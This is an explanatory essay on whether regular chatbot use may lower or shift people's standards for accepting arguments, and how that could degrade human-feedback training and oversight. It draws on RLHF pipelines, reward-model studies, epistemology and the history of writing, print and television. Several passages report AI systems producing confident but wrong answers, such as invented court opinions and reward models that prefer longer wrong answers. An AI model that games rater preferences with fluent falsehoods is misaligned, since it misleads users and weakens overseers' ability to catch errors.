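# How conversational AI might shift the standards people use to judge arguments

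## Standards of judgment and how human feedback trains AI

Conversational AI is any system that is built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and answers questions in ordinary language over one or more turns. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. More than 1.2 billion people use it every week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a December 2026 news item relaying a Bloomberg report of a company briefing. Its leading uses are practical guidance, writing and looking for information. Outside work, requests for information or clarification are the largest category of messages from individual accounts, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

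People who get many of their answers from conversational AI may come to judge answers differently. That would matter to them and to the companies that build these systems, which train their models partly on human judgments of which answers are good. If those judgments get worse, the models may get worse too, and the people best placed to notice would be those whose judgment had declined. This concern is hard to test, partly because "judging differently" can mean several things that look much the same to an observer.

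### What a standard of judgment is

A standard of judgment is the rule, often unspoken, by which a person decides whether a claim or argument is good enough to accept. Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure gets a headache at eleven at night and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. Such questions are common. OpenAI counts 40 million people who ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, and seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*.

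She sees two answers. One has three flat sentences and a link to a health service's page. It says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some blood-pressure drugs work less well, and that she should ask a pharmacist first. The other is a warm, well-organised paragraph with no source. It reads better, but it wrongly says that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure or on her tablets.

A voter's choice between two answers depends partly on her criterion weights, meaning how much each quality of an answer (accuracy, sources, clarity, length, tone) counts in her verdict. It also depends on her acceptance threshold, which is how good an answer must seem before she accepts it at all. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this vote by giving each answer a perceived quality, q, and the voter a threshold, r. The voter rejects both answers if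 both have q below r, and otherwise picks the one with the higher q. The weights are part of how q is calculated. In the simplest version, q is the sum of the answer's qualities, each multiplied by its weight.

### Changes that look alike from outside

Suppose the same woman uses ChatGPT every day for a year. She would once have wanted a source, but now she accepts the fluent paragraph and takes the pill.

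Her threshold for accepting an answer may have dropped. She now accepts an unsourced answer, though she still thinks the sourced one is better and would say so if she saw the two together. Thresholds can also rise, as Chen and colleagues found when they tracked votes on unchanged models at a public rating site.

A person may instead give less weight to sources and more to smooth explanations than she used to. Given a sourced answer and a smoothly explained one, she picks the smooth one, but her standards may be as high overall as before. She might even have become harder to please, and reject correct answers because they are clumsily written.

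A third explanation is that she deferred, accepting the answer without judging it, much as she would take a pharmacist's word. In that case, she didn't apply her old standard that night, but she may still have it, and she might grade the two answers as well as ever if someone asked her to.

Changing someone's standards differs from persuading them of one claim. If a chatbot convinces someone that ibuprofen is harmless, that belief will distort how they judge answers about ibuprofen, but not answers about mortgages or the French Revolution. A changed standard would affect those too. So an experiment in which an AI answer changes people's minds about a topic is not, by itself, evidence that their standards have changed. Researchers would need to find an effect on questions the AI never discussed with the participants.

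Perceived quality also depends on how closely a person looks, which Chen and colleagues include in their model. Someone who stops following links will find fewer flaws in the same answer, while someone who starts reading more carefully will find more and reject it more often, even if their weights and threshold stay the same.

### From verdicts to a trained model

Raters are people whose verdicts on model answers developers use to train or evaluate a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many raters' verdicts to build a second model that predicts which answers raters will like, then train the original model to produce those answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such pipeline, built at the chip maker NVIDIA, from start to finish.

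The process starts with questions that real users had typed into chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 answer each question. Three to five raters then independently make a pairwise comparison, judging which answer is better. They choose from six options, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie, and explain their choice in a sentence or two. A rater who finds both answers worthless can mark that neither is valid. Raters may search the internet to check facts, but they may not use language models. Over 6,400 people took part, producing a little over 40,000 compared pairs.

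Before using the verdicts, the team kept the three that agreed best for each pair. They averaged those three, or dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This is a sensible way to catch a careless rater, but it would not catch a change of standard that most raters shared, because the few who had kept the old standard would look like the outliers. Wang and colleagues report high agreement among raters (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but this does not rule out such a change either, since raters can agree closely and all be wrong.

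Next comes the reward model, which stands in for the raters, since they could not possibly read every answer a model produces in training. Wang and colleagues took an existing language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and added a layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard piece of statistics for paired comparisons:

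P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the comparisons, and a gap of two points gives it about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predictions unchanged. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Wang and colleagues use a scaled version that gives more weight to strong preferences than to slight ones.

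In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The raters never see these answers. The effect can be large. Training with one of the team's reward models raised Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

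In mathematics, logic and competitive programming, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones, without human raters. Wang and colleagues see human feedback as important for tasks with no easy check, such as writing an engaging story. Much everyday advice is also hard to check.

### What a change of weights does to the scores

In the ibuprofen example, suppose the plain, correct answer (A) has one unit of correctness and no fluency, and the fluent, wrong answer (B) has the reverse. If raters give correctness a weight of 2 and fluency a weight of 1, A scores 2, B scores 1, and raters prefer A in about 73% of comparisons.

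| Raters' standard | Score of A (correct, plain) | Score of B (wrong, fluent) | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 2, fluency 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Correctness 1, fluency 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Correctness 2, fluency 1, but nobody notices B's error | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Correctness 2, fluency 1, threshold one point higher (scores measured from the threshold) | 1 | 0 | 73% |

Swapping the weights turns a clear win for the correct answer into a clear loss. The same loss occurs if raters value correctness as much as ever but miss B's mistake, because B then gets credit for both correctness and fluency. The votes match exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but in general it may be impossible to tell from votes alone whether raters have stopped caring about accuracy or stopped looking for errors. The two problems would need different remedies, because better checking tools would help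 careless raters but do little for indifferent ones.

The change can affect training even if only some raters make it. If one rater in ten has swapped weights, A's share falls from 73% to about 68%. The reward model fits a single set of scores to the whole group, so it then puts the two answers about 0.78 points apart instead of 1. If half the raters have swapped, the gap disappears. If more than half have, the wrong answer scores higher and training pushes the AI towards it.

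In this example, a third answer that was both correct and fluent would score 3 under either set of weights and beat both A and B. The weights matter mainly when a model can't produce such an answer and has to trade one quality against the other, especially if it doesn't know the right answer but can easily write a confident one.

Reward models do learn weights of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in which one is right and the other contains an error. Their English-language reward model preferred the right answer 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. A model they trained the same way on verdicts on answers in other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the weight on length came at least partly from the training data.

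Wang and colleagues told the raters of their programming data to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those raters' judgments chose the right answer in 94.0% of RM-Bench pairs where that answer also had the advantage in length or formatting, but in only 52.2%, barely above chance, where the wrong answer had it. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure to the instructions about style. They did not have other raters judge the same code under different instructions, so this explanation is untested. Still, the result is what one would expect if reward models learn the criteria raters apply.

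### Where the threshold still matters

The last row of the table shows a threshold that moves by the same amount for both answers. This doesn't affect the comparison, because subtracting the same number from two scores leaves their difference unchanged: (2 − r) − (1 − r) = 1 for any r. A threshold that falls only for smooth answers does affect it, but that is really a change of weights. Chen and colleagues give a psychological reason to expect that a shared shift won't affect comparisons. Choosing the better of two answers side by side doesn't require people to hold a reference in mind, whereas calling one answer good or bad does, and that reference can drift with experience.

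Absolute verdicts, unlike comparisons, can change when a person's standard shifts. Suppose a person gives a thumbs up to any answer that scores above a threshold, and the answers keep their original scores of 2 for the correct one and 1 for the wrong one. With a threshold of 1.5, only the correct answer passes. At 0.5 both pass, and at 2.5 both fail. In each case the person would still prefer the correct answer about 73% of the time. A pass/fail label may therefore mean something different a year later, and as Chen and colleagues point out, the human feedback that trains language models mixes absolute and relative judgments.

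The threshold affects even a dataset made of comparisons. Wang and colleagues removed every pair that at least one rater had marked as having no valid answer. Stricter raters would remove more pairs, presumably on the questions that models handle worst, while laxer raters would leave in more pairs where both answers are bad. Chen and colleagues make the related point that a higher threshold changes which comparisons end in a decision, so the winning shares stay the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble the ones that remain.

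Oversight, in which people check what an AI system does or says to catch its errors, relies heavily on absolute judgments. An engineer reviewing an AI-written program usually has only that program and must decide whether it is good enough. If the engineer's standard drops, more mistakes get through, even if the engineer can still tell which of two programs is better.

### From AI use to standards, and from standards to feedback

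Conversational AI would weaken human feedback in the way people fear only if two conditions hold. First, regular use would have to change the weights or the threshold that people apply to new questions, or make them defer so habitually that they no longer apply a standard. Testing this requires following people over time, or comparing heavier users with otherwise similar lighter users, on material with known right answers. Second, raters whose standards had changed would have to give verdicts that lead to worse models or let more errors past. Researchers can study this without knowing what causes bad verdicts, by training models on verdicts they know to be flawed.

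Either link could hold while the other fails. Raters are not a random sample of users. Wang and colleagues required raters of science answers to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have work experience in software, and gave them all written guidelines. Such raters might keep the same standards at work even if their habits at home had changed. On the other hand, a ban on using language models during rating cannot change standards that raters have already formed in their own conversations with chatbots.

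## Why fluent answers might change what people accept, and the objections

Theorists have offered several reasons to expect that regular use of conversational AI will change what people accept. The simplest starts from the fact that good writing has become easy to produce, and it doesn't require people themselves to change.

### Good prose as a sign of care

Before language models, a clear, well-organised page took time to write and usually some knowledge of the subject. Writers who took that trouble had often taken the trouble to check their facts as well. Readers could therefore sensibly treat fluency (how easily a text reads) as a cue, meaning a surface feature that people use as a sign of quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what such a cue is worth:

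odds after reading = odds before reading × P(fluent if careful) / P(fluent if careless)

Suppose a reader meets 100 texts by careful writers, 60 of them fluent, and 100 by careless writers, 20 of them fluent. Of the 80 fluent texts, 60 are careful, so knowing that a text is fluent raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 75%. If she accepts any text with more than a 70% chance of being careful, she accepts all 80 fluent texts, including the 20 careless ones.

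If every writer now has a language model, all 200 texts are fluent, the fraction falls to 1, and the chance that a fluent text is careful is 50%. A reader who hasn't noticed the change still puts that chance at 75% and accepts all 200, including 100 careless ones. She accepts five times as many careless texts as before, even though her weights and threshold haven't changed.

If a single chatbot writes its right and wrong answers equally well, fluency is little help in telling them apart. How much this matters depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it is right 95% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 19 to 1. A reader who still multiplies those odds by 3 because the answer is fluent gets 57 to 1. She is right to accept most of what she reads, but she expects one error in 58 answers when the real rate is one in 20.

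In this case the old standard is the problem, and the remedy is to give fluency less weight. Employers on the job site Freelancer.com seem to have done so. A cover letter that closely matched the job post used to be a sign of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that among applicants who used the site's AI writing tool, more effort went with a weaker match, although letters matched better than before at every level of effort. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how closely letters matched the post and whether applicants got callbacks fell by 52% after such a tool became available. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Part of it could have happened without any change in employers' standards, because letters that all look alike can't predict much. But employers also began to rely more on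 applicants' work histories, which suggests that they had changed what they looked for.

Readers don't always adapt to the spread of AI writing tools. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages. One possible reason for the difference is that an employer reads many letters for the same job and can see that they have all become polished, while someone who reads one message or one chatbot answer has nothing to compare it with.

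Researchers could test whether people are using fluency as an outdated clue to accuracy or have come to like it for its own sake. They could show readers a series of fluent answers and reveal which ones were wrong. Readers who had used fluency only as a clue to accuracy should start to discount it, while the others would keep choosing fluent answers.

### Answers that arrive finished

A reader with an outdated cue is still judging, if badly. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people will stop judging. Their name for this is epistemia, a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation and people feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

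1. A search engine returns documents and leaves the user to decide which to believe. A chatbot returns one answer, in which the differences between sources have disappeared.
2. The answer shows no doubt, conflict or evidence, so the user has little to evaluate.
3. People take fluent, confident wording as a sign of accuracy when they have nothing better to go on.
4. Users therefore come to ask what sounds right instead of what the evidence supports.

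Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the harm would remain even if every answer were true, because what people lose is the practice of judging.

They also hold that language models have no metacognition, meaning that they cannot monitor their own uncertainty. That claim is much more contentious, and the argument about users does not need it. A model that tracked its doubts perfectly but left them out of its answers would put the user in the same position, while one that couldn't track them could still show two conflicting sources side by side. The user is affected by what appears on the screen, and designers can change that. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, points out that users can also ask follow-up questions and challenge a mistaken premise.

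People also get answers without supporting evidence from human experts. A pharmacist may warn a customer against combining two medicines without explaining why, and few people think this harms the customer's judgment. The argument that chatbots change people's standards therefore has to assume that people who accept chatbot answers unexamined carry the habit over to material that does show its evidence. Researchers could test this by giving two documents that disagree to regular chatbot users and to similar people who seldom use chatbots, with no AI involved. If the habit has spread, the regular users should compare the documents less carefully than the other group. If they merely defer to chatbots, they should compare them just as well.

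A different experiment would test whether people accept answers because they look finished. Users would see the same answers with the doubts and disagreements put back in. If they still accepted the answers without checking them, the cause would more likely be trust in the source.

### From private habits to shared norms

People learn partly from teachers, colleagues and editors how much support a claim needs. Hila (2024) builds an argument on this in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, starting from two ways a belief can be justified. A student who has followed a proof of Pythagoras' theorem has what Hila calls reflective justification, because she has access to the reasons the theorem is true. A carpenter who uses the theorem to square a frame may know only that it always works. The carpenter's belief is still justified under reliabilism, a theory championed by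 the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which counts a belief as justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs.

Nobody can work out everything for themselves. Commuters trust engineers' work when they cross bridges, and engineers use equations they did not derive. Hila's theory of collective epistemology treats justification as something the members of a society hold collectively. This arrangement works as long as people reason things through in their own field and keep checking whether their sources in other fields deserve trust.

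In Hila's account, language models pass on conclusions that people have already reasoned out, without having access to the reasons, and do so reliably enough to weaken the incentive to understand anything. If enough individuals stop working through the reasons, fewer people in the society can say why its beliefs are true. Hila calls this a local-to-global effect. The lower social norm then influences individuals, which is the global-to-local effect. For example, in an office where "the AI confirmed it" settles a question, someone who still works through the reasons is doing work that nobody asks for.

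The harm from outsourcing depends heavily on who does it. It does no harm if a million commuters never learn structural engineering, but it might if a few hundred engineers no longer understand their own building codes. Hila speaks of a "critical mass" without estimating its size, and also suggests that outsourcing might limit itself, because people would again have a reason to think for themselves if reliable knowledge stagnated. But someone would first have to notice the stagnation, and Hila expects the same erosion to damage people's ability to oversee error-prone systems.

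Institutions can also slow changes in what people accept. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) notes that a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented.

The premise that models only pass on what people already know has become harder to defend. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) describes a physicist who worked with an AI system and finished in two weeks a calculation that would have taken months without it. If AI can help produce new knowledge, there is less reason to fear that the supply of shared knowledge will run out. But people may still lose the ability to explain why their beliefs are true.

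Researchers should study people who rarely use AI but work or study among heavy users. If shared norms have moved, these people's standards should have fallen too. If only personal habits have changed, they should judge arguments much like people in places where few use AI.

### Seeing one's own reasoning as text production

Capraro, who helped develop the idea of epistemia, has since proposed a more indirect route in *LLMorphism* (2026). The title refers to the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People have long taken fluent language as evidence of a mind. Now that machines produce it too, people may reason in reverse and infer from the shared fluency that humans might think the way these machines do.

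Capraro suggests that the belief could spread by analogy and through vocabulary, as people routinely use terms like "training data" and "hallucination" to describe their own minds. People have previously described the mind in terms of hydraulics, clockwork and computers. Capraro concludes that if people see reasoning as "just" pattern completion, they may feel less need to demand evidence and may come to think that a fluent argument is as good as an argument can be.

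Capraro presents these consequences as hypotheses and says there is no direct evidence yet on how common the belief is or what effects it has. The last step looks weak, because a belief about how people produce arguments doesn't settle how to judge them. Someone can think a chess player's brain only matches patterns and still see that a move loses the queen. The belief could even make people stricter, since anyone who thinks humans also make up plausible stories has a reason to ask them for more evidence.

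An experiment could at least settle the direction of the effect. Some participants, chosen at random, would read an essay that likens human thought to a language model. All participants would then grade arguments by human writers, some with evidence and some without. If Capraro is right, those who read the essay should give the two kinds of argument more similar grades.

### The case that people are hard to fool

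The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much better judges than these arguments imply. His case, made in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, begins with evolution. If listening to others had usually harmed the listener, humans would have evolved to stop listening. Yet they depend on communication for almost everything, so they must have ways of sorting good information from bad. Sperber and colleagues named these mental checks "epistemic vigilance" in a 2010 paper, *Epistemic Vigilance*.

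Mercier describes three main checks that people apply to a claim. They compare it with what they already believe. If it clashes, a good enough argument can still win them over, and so can a source they consider competent and well-intentioned. In experiments with short logic puzzles, people who feel sure of a wrong answer change their minds quite easily when someone explains the right one. When people see someone else's estimate of a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, they move about a third of the way towards it. He says tired or distracted people change their minds less than usual.

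That last point conflicts with the fear that inattentive users will accept whatever a chatbot tells them. Kubsch, for instance, holds that people accept a claim without checking it unless they doubt it enough for checking to seem worth the effort. Researchers could test the two views by having people read chatbot answers while doing a second task. If Mercier is right, the distraction should make them less willing to change their minds, whereas Kubsch's account suggests that they would accept more errors.

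Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he isn't worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he knows little about language models. His main reason is that attention is scarce, so another thousand propaganda articles would find no readers. This is a good reply to fears about mass propaganda, but it doesn't fit conversational AI well, because chatbot users bring their own questions and want to read the answers. Mercier also thinks that a philosopher would persuade far more readers by talking with each of them in person than by writing a book, but that such conversations are hard to scale up. Chatbots have largely removed that obstacle.

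The evidence that people respond to the quality of AI arguments is mixed. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* quotes the researcher Esther Boissin, who found no difference in effect when the same counterarguments were labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. She concludes that people respond to content, but the content was the same under both labels, so this comparison can't show that better arguments are more persuasive. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments about politics tend to be the least accurate.

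Kubsch accepts that people have the checks Mercier describes, but argues that chatbots deprive those checks of good evidence. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation, has interests that a listener can weigh, and faces consequences for being wrong. A language model can sound just as confident with nothing at stake. Training models on what readers prefer makes that tone more common, whether or not the content is right. Kubsch's argument somewhat neglects that AI companies also have reputations to lose, but a company's general reputation is little help in judging a single answer.

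That leaves checking the content, which depends on what the reader knows. Kubsch's example is a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. She might get the right answer, that some of the energy turns into heat and sound as the ball squashes against the floor. She might instead be told that each bounce uses up energy, which is wrong, and she will reject it at once if she knows that energy is conserved. Or she might read that gravity does "negative work" on the way up, so that some energy dissipates. This is also wrong, but it may not contradict anything she thinks of. To catch the error, she has to work out that the ball regains on the way down whatever kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. If she doesn't, she may accept the answer because its terms sound impressive.

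The checks Mercier describes should therefore work best on familiar topics and worst on the topics people most need to ask about. When people can't assess the content themselves, Kubsch expects good judges to consult someone else or suspend judgment, and poor judges to go by the tone.

To measure any decline, Kubsch uses two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones. The criterion is how readily they accept claims in general, which corresponds to their acceptance threshold. The rows below use invented numbers and the standard version of the theory.

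| | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | – |
| A year later, case A | 98 of 100 | 60 of 100 | Same sensitivity, lower threshold |
| A year later, case B | 80 of 100 | 45 of 100 | Lower sensitivity, about the same threshold |

The test has to use material of the same kind and difficulty both times. If a reader's only trouble is that fluency is no longer a useful guide to quality, she would then score the same as before, even though she makes more mistakes with the texts she reads in daily life.

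### Relying on a source that is usually right

Accepting an answer without examining it may be sensible. Kubsch points out that scientists who insisted on checking everything would lose the benefit of dividing up the work. Mallory notes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that trusting a bot may sometimes be more rational than trusting another person.

Even in medicine, a person can have good statistical grounds for relying on a chatbot. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5–13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. Suppose the lower figure is right and the woman with the headache is a fair judge of medical advice, who doubts 70% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe ones. Out of 100 answers, she would doubt an average of 3.5 of the 5 unsafe ones and 28.5 of the 95 safe ones, so 89% of the answers she doubted would be safe. If she rejected every answer she doubted,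 she would throw out about eight safe answers for each unsafe one. That may be worthwhile when she can quickly call a pharmacist instead and the danger is a bad drug interaction, but it would not be for advice on removing a stain.

People who rely on a chatbot for this reason still apply a standard, but to the source instead of the claim. One way to identify them is to replace the model with a worse one that writes just as well. After encountering some of its errors, they should accept less from it. People whose threshold for accepting claims had simply dropped would accept as much as before, and would also accept unsupported claims from strangers.

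A rater who relies on the model fails at her job, even if her reliance is well founded. Developers ask for human verdicts to get information that the model can't supply. If she approves an answer because models are usually right, her verdict adds no information, and the errors she was there to catch go into the training data.

### Why chatbots are hard to size up

To rely on a source rationally, people need some idea of how reliable it is. Magnus considers five methods people commonly use to decide whether to believe what they read, and argues that each is poorly suited to chatbots.

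| Method | Why it works with ordinary sources | Magnus's objection for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources have earned trust | A chatbot has no concern for truth |
| Style | People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics | A chatbot can write like a physicist whatever the content |
| Plausible content | Sincere speakers mark their guesses as guesses | Its confident or timid wording doesn't separate facts from guesses, though readers can still reject absurd claims |
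| Calibration (testing a source on what one already knows) | A source's reliability rarely runs out exactly where the reader's knowledge does | Good answers on one topic say little about the next |
| Sampling | A range of sources can confirm a claim | Asking several chatbots adds little, and asking other sources makes the chatbot unnecessary |

The objection about authority seems the weakest. People rightly rely on thermometers, which have no concern for truth. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock.

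The point about calibration is more serious. Magnus found that ChatGPT gave quite a good explanation of the "argument from inductive risk", a much-discussed idea in the philosophy of science. But it made serious mistakes about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. In one answer it attributed the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis. A reader who had tested ChatGPT on the familiar topic would have trusted its wrong answers on the obscure one. The example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and newer systems may well get it right. The problem would remain wherever a model is weakest on obscure subjects, because readers also know least about them.

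Magnus doubts that published error rates would help much, because reliability varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the question. Heersmink and colleagues add that users can't see how the system works, while its fluent conversation encourages them to trust it. Pritchard (2026) argues that generative AI is untrustworthy. But error rates for a particular field, like those in the medical audit, do help users judge how far to trust answers in that field, at least until the next version.

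Researchers could test whether users can tell when to rely on a chatbot by measuring, topic by topic, how often it is right and how often people accept its answers. If people accept fewer answers on topics where the chatbot is less accurate, they have found some workable cue that Magnus overlooked. His worry is justified if they accept answers on obscure topics as readily as answers on familiar ones.

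Magnus compares the current doubts with those about Wikipedia about twenty years ago. People came to accept Wikipedia, but its policies also changed in ways that made misinformation harder to introduce. When people begin to accept more from a new source, they may have become less demanding, or the source may have become more accurate. Researchers need a record of the source's accuracy over the same years to know which.

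## What earlier media did to standards of evidence

People have worried that new media would spoil their judgment since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that people who learn from writing will have "the show of wisdom without the reality". Scribner and Cole (1978) quote the warning in *Literacy without Schooling*, and later writers have made equally large claims about print, television and search engines. Much of the research on these media examines what people believe or how they vote. Less of it examines how people decide whether a claim is good enough to accept, and the quality of that work varies a lot.

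### Writing and the Vai script

The best-known claims about writing are optimistic. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) argued that writing made new forms of criticism possible. One of its examples is the founding story of Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. When outsiders first wrote the story down, around 1900, the founder had seven sons and the state had seven divisions. Two divisions then disappeared, and sixty years after the story was first recorded, people said that the founder had had five sons. Only someone with the written version could see that the story had changed.

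In a later statement, reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody says that writing gave more room for scepticism and logic by laying words out before the reader's eyes. Ong, in *Writing Restructures Thought*, points out that a spoken word exists only while it is vanishing. By the time a speaker reaches the end of "nevertheless", the beginning has gone. A reader who reaches the end of a written argument can still check it against the start. Ong's *Orality and Literacy* (1982) builds a general theory of literate thinking on this contrast. The psychologist David Olson calls this idea the "literacy hypothesis".

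Writing may have changed people's standards as well as their opinions, because a reader who can compare two versions can demand consistency from any text. This hypothesis is hard to test where children learn to read at school, since schools teach many other things too. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield found that schoolchildren in Senegal sorted pictures more flexibly than children who didn't go to school, and explained their sorting better. She took this as a sign of abstract thinking and linked it to written language, but her comparison could not separate the effects of reading from those of the rest of schooling.

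Scribner and Cole studied literacy without schooling among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it without schools or professional teachers, and used it for letters, business accounts and lists of who had given what at a funeral. The fieldwork ran from 1973 to 1978, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018), a review of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book about it.

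They first tested more than 700 adults, partly with the kinds of sorting and reasoning tasks that others had used as evidence for the effects of literacy. People with more schooling did better, but reading the Vai script made no significant difference on any of these tasks.

Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that learning to read teaches people to analyse language. They asked people to define words, to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, and to reason from the premises of a syllogism. The syllogisms come closest to testing standards of evidence, because a person has to accept or reject a conclusion from the stated premises alone. Script readers did slightly better on some tasks, such as explaining grammatical errors, but showed no general improvement. People who did well on one task were hardly more likely than others to do well on another, so the tasks did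 not seem to draw on any single skill that reading could have improved.

In the last round, the researchers based their test on something Vai readers already did, which was write letters. A letter has to tell an absent person everything they need to know, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Script readers gave much more of the necessary information. They also nearly always began by saying what sort of game it was, just as a good Vai letter begins by stating its purpose.

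The script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they recognize words. In another experiment, advanced readers were better than everyone else at understanding recorded sentences spoken one syllable at a time, but reading experience made no difference when the sentences were spoken one word at a time.

Practice with the script therefore improved the skills people used with it, and closely related ones, but not reasoning in general. People were not randomly assigned to learn the script, but if anything this makes the negative result more convincing. If brighter or more curious people had chosen to learn it, they should have outscored the others even if reading had no effect.

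The study has two important limits. Few Vai used their script to compare arguments, and Scribner and Cole themselves thought that critical analysis of texts might build analytic skills where letter-writing did not. They also distinguished literacy's effects on a person from its effects over the course of history, which were Goody and Watt's main concern. A society with written records may become more critical even if learning to read does little for each reader, because anyone can ask a literate neighbour what the records contain. The Vai results are strong evidence against the idea that literacy by itself transforms a person's reasoning, but much weaker evidence about how archives affect a society over centuries.

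### Print and the people who vouched for it

Print may also have changed standards of evidence by making texts easier to compare. A hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year, according to the historian Eisenstein (1968) in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*. An early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. Scholars who had travelled from library to library could now buy different books and consult them side by side at home. Eisenstein thinks this ended the age of the commentator devoted to a single text and began an age of cross-referencing.

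She used the same argument against historians who thought print did little for new theories because printers mostly reproduced old books. She replied that a larger supply of old texts may have helped people form new theories. A reader with books by three ancient authorities on the planets, instead of one, might notice that they could not all be right.

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein also emphasized fixity. Hand-copied texts pick up new errors with each copy, whereas a printed edition gives readers in many cities the same words, so they can argue about the same passage and correct it for everyone.

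The historian Adrian Johns disputed this in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing, according to the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass, that early printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts. Printers often sold them in small runs to narrow groups. *Printing practice done by the book*, a Times Higher Education review of Johns, mentions piracy, unauthorised abridgement and plagiarism. Buyers could not assume that a printed page contained what its author had written.

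On this view, people had to make print trustworthy. *the royal society and the profession of knowledge*, by kfitz, quotes Johns on some of the ways writers did this. They formed groups and pooled their resources. A group could become a licenser of books and vouch for their contents by putting its name on the title page. Writers also invented the learned periodical, with rules that limited what printers and booksellers could do to a text. They tried to regulate how people read, too, so that there would be debate without too much conflict. The *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal associated with London's Royal Society, first appeared in 1665, some two centuries after Gutenberg began printing.

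Historians still disagree about Eisenstein's main claim, that printing had revolutionary effects. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited her thesis, but argues that her main claim is even stronger than she first proposed. Eisenstein reaffirmed it in a later edition of her work.

Johns's objection weakens the argument from fixity more than it weakens the argument from comparison. A reader who owned two unreliable books could still see where they contradicted each other, but to decide which to believe, she needed the licensers and journals that Johns describes. Printing did not in itself favor reliable texts. The earliest dated products of Gutenberg's trade were indulgences (church certificates that remitted punishment for sin), and printers soon used their presses for advertising and official propaganda.

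All this evidence is weaker than the Vai research in one respect, because historians can't compare Europe with a similar place that had no printing presses, and religion and trade were changing at the same time. Eisenstein called her claims conjectures. She was fairly confident about the number of books, which anyone can estimate from the output of presses, but wrote that effects on readers were "more intangible" and left a large margin for uncertainty.

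### Television and Italian voters

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American media critic Neil Postman argued that print had trained the public to follow long arguments and look for evidence and contradictions, and that television was undoing this by turning news, politics and religion into entertainment. He thought viewers came to judge whether a statement was true by whether the person on the screen seemed credible, giving more weight to performance and less to evidence. Postman supported this claim with history and examples, such as nineteenth-century audiences who sat through hours of political debate, but he did not test it on viewers.

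Researchers have since measured lasting effects of television, though not exactly the ones Postman had in mind. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, working paper 2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2019) studies the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset channels in Italy. In the 1980s the channels showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, and they had no news programmes until 1991. They reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990.

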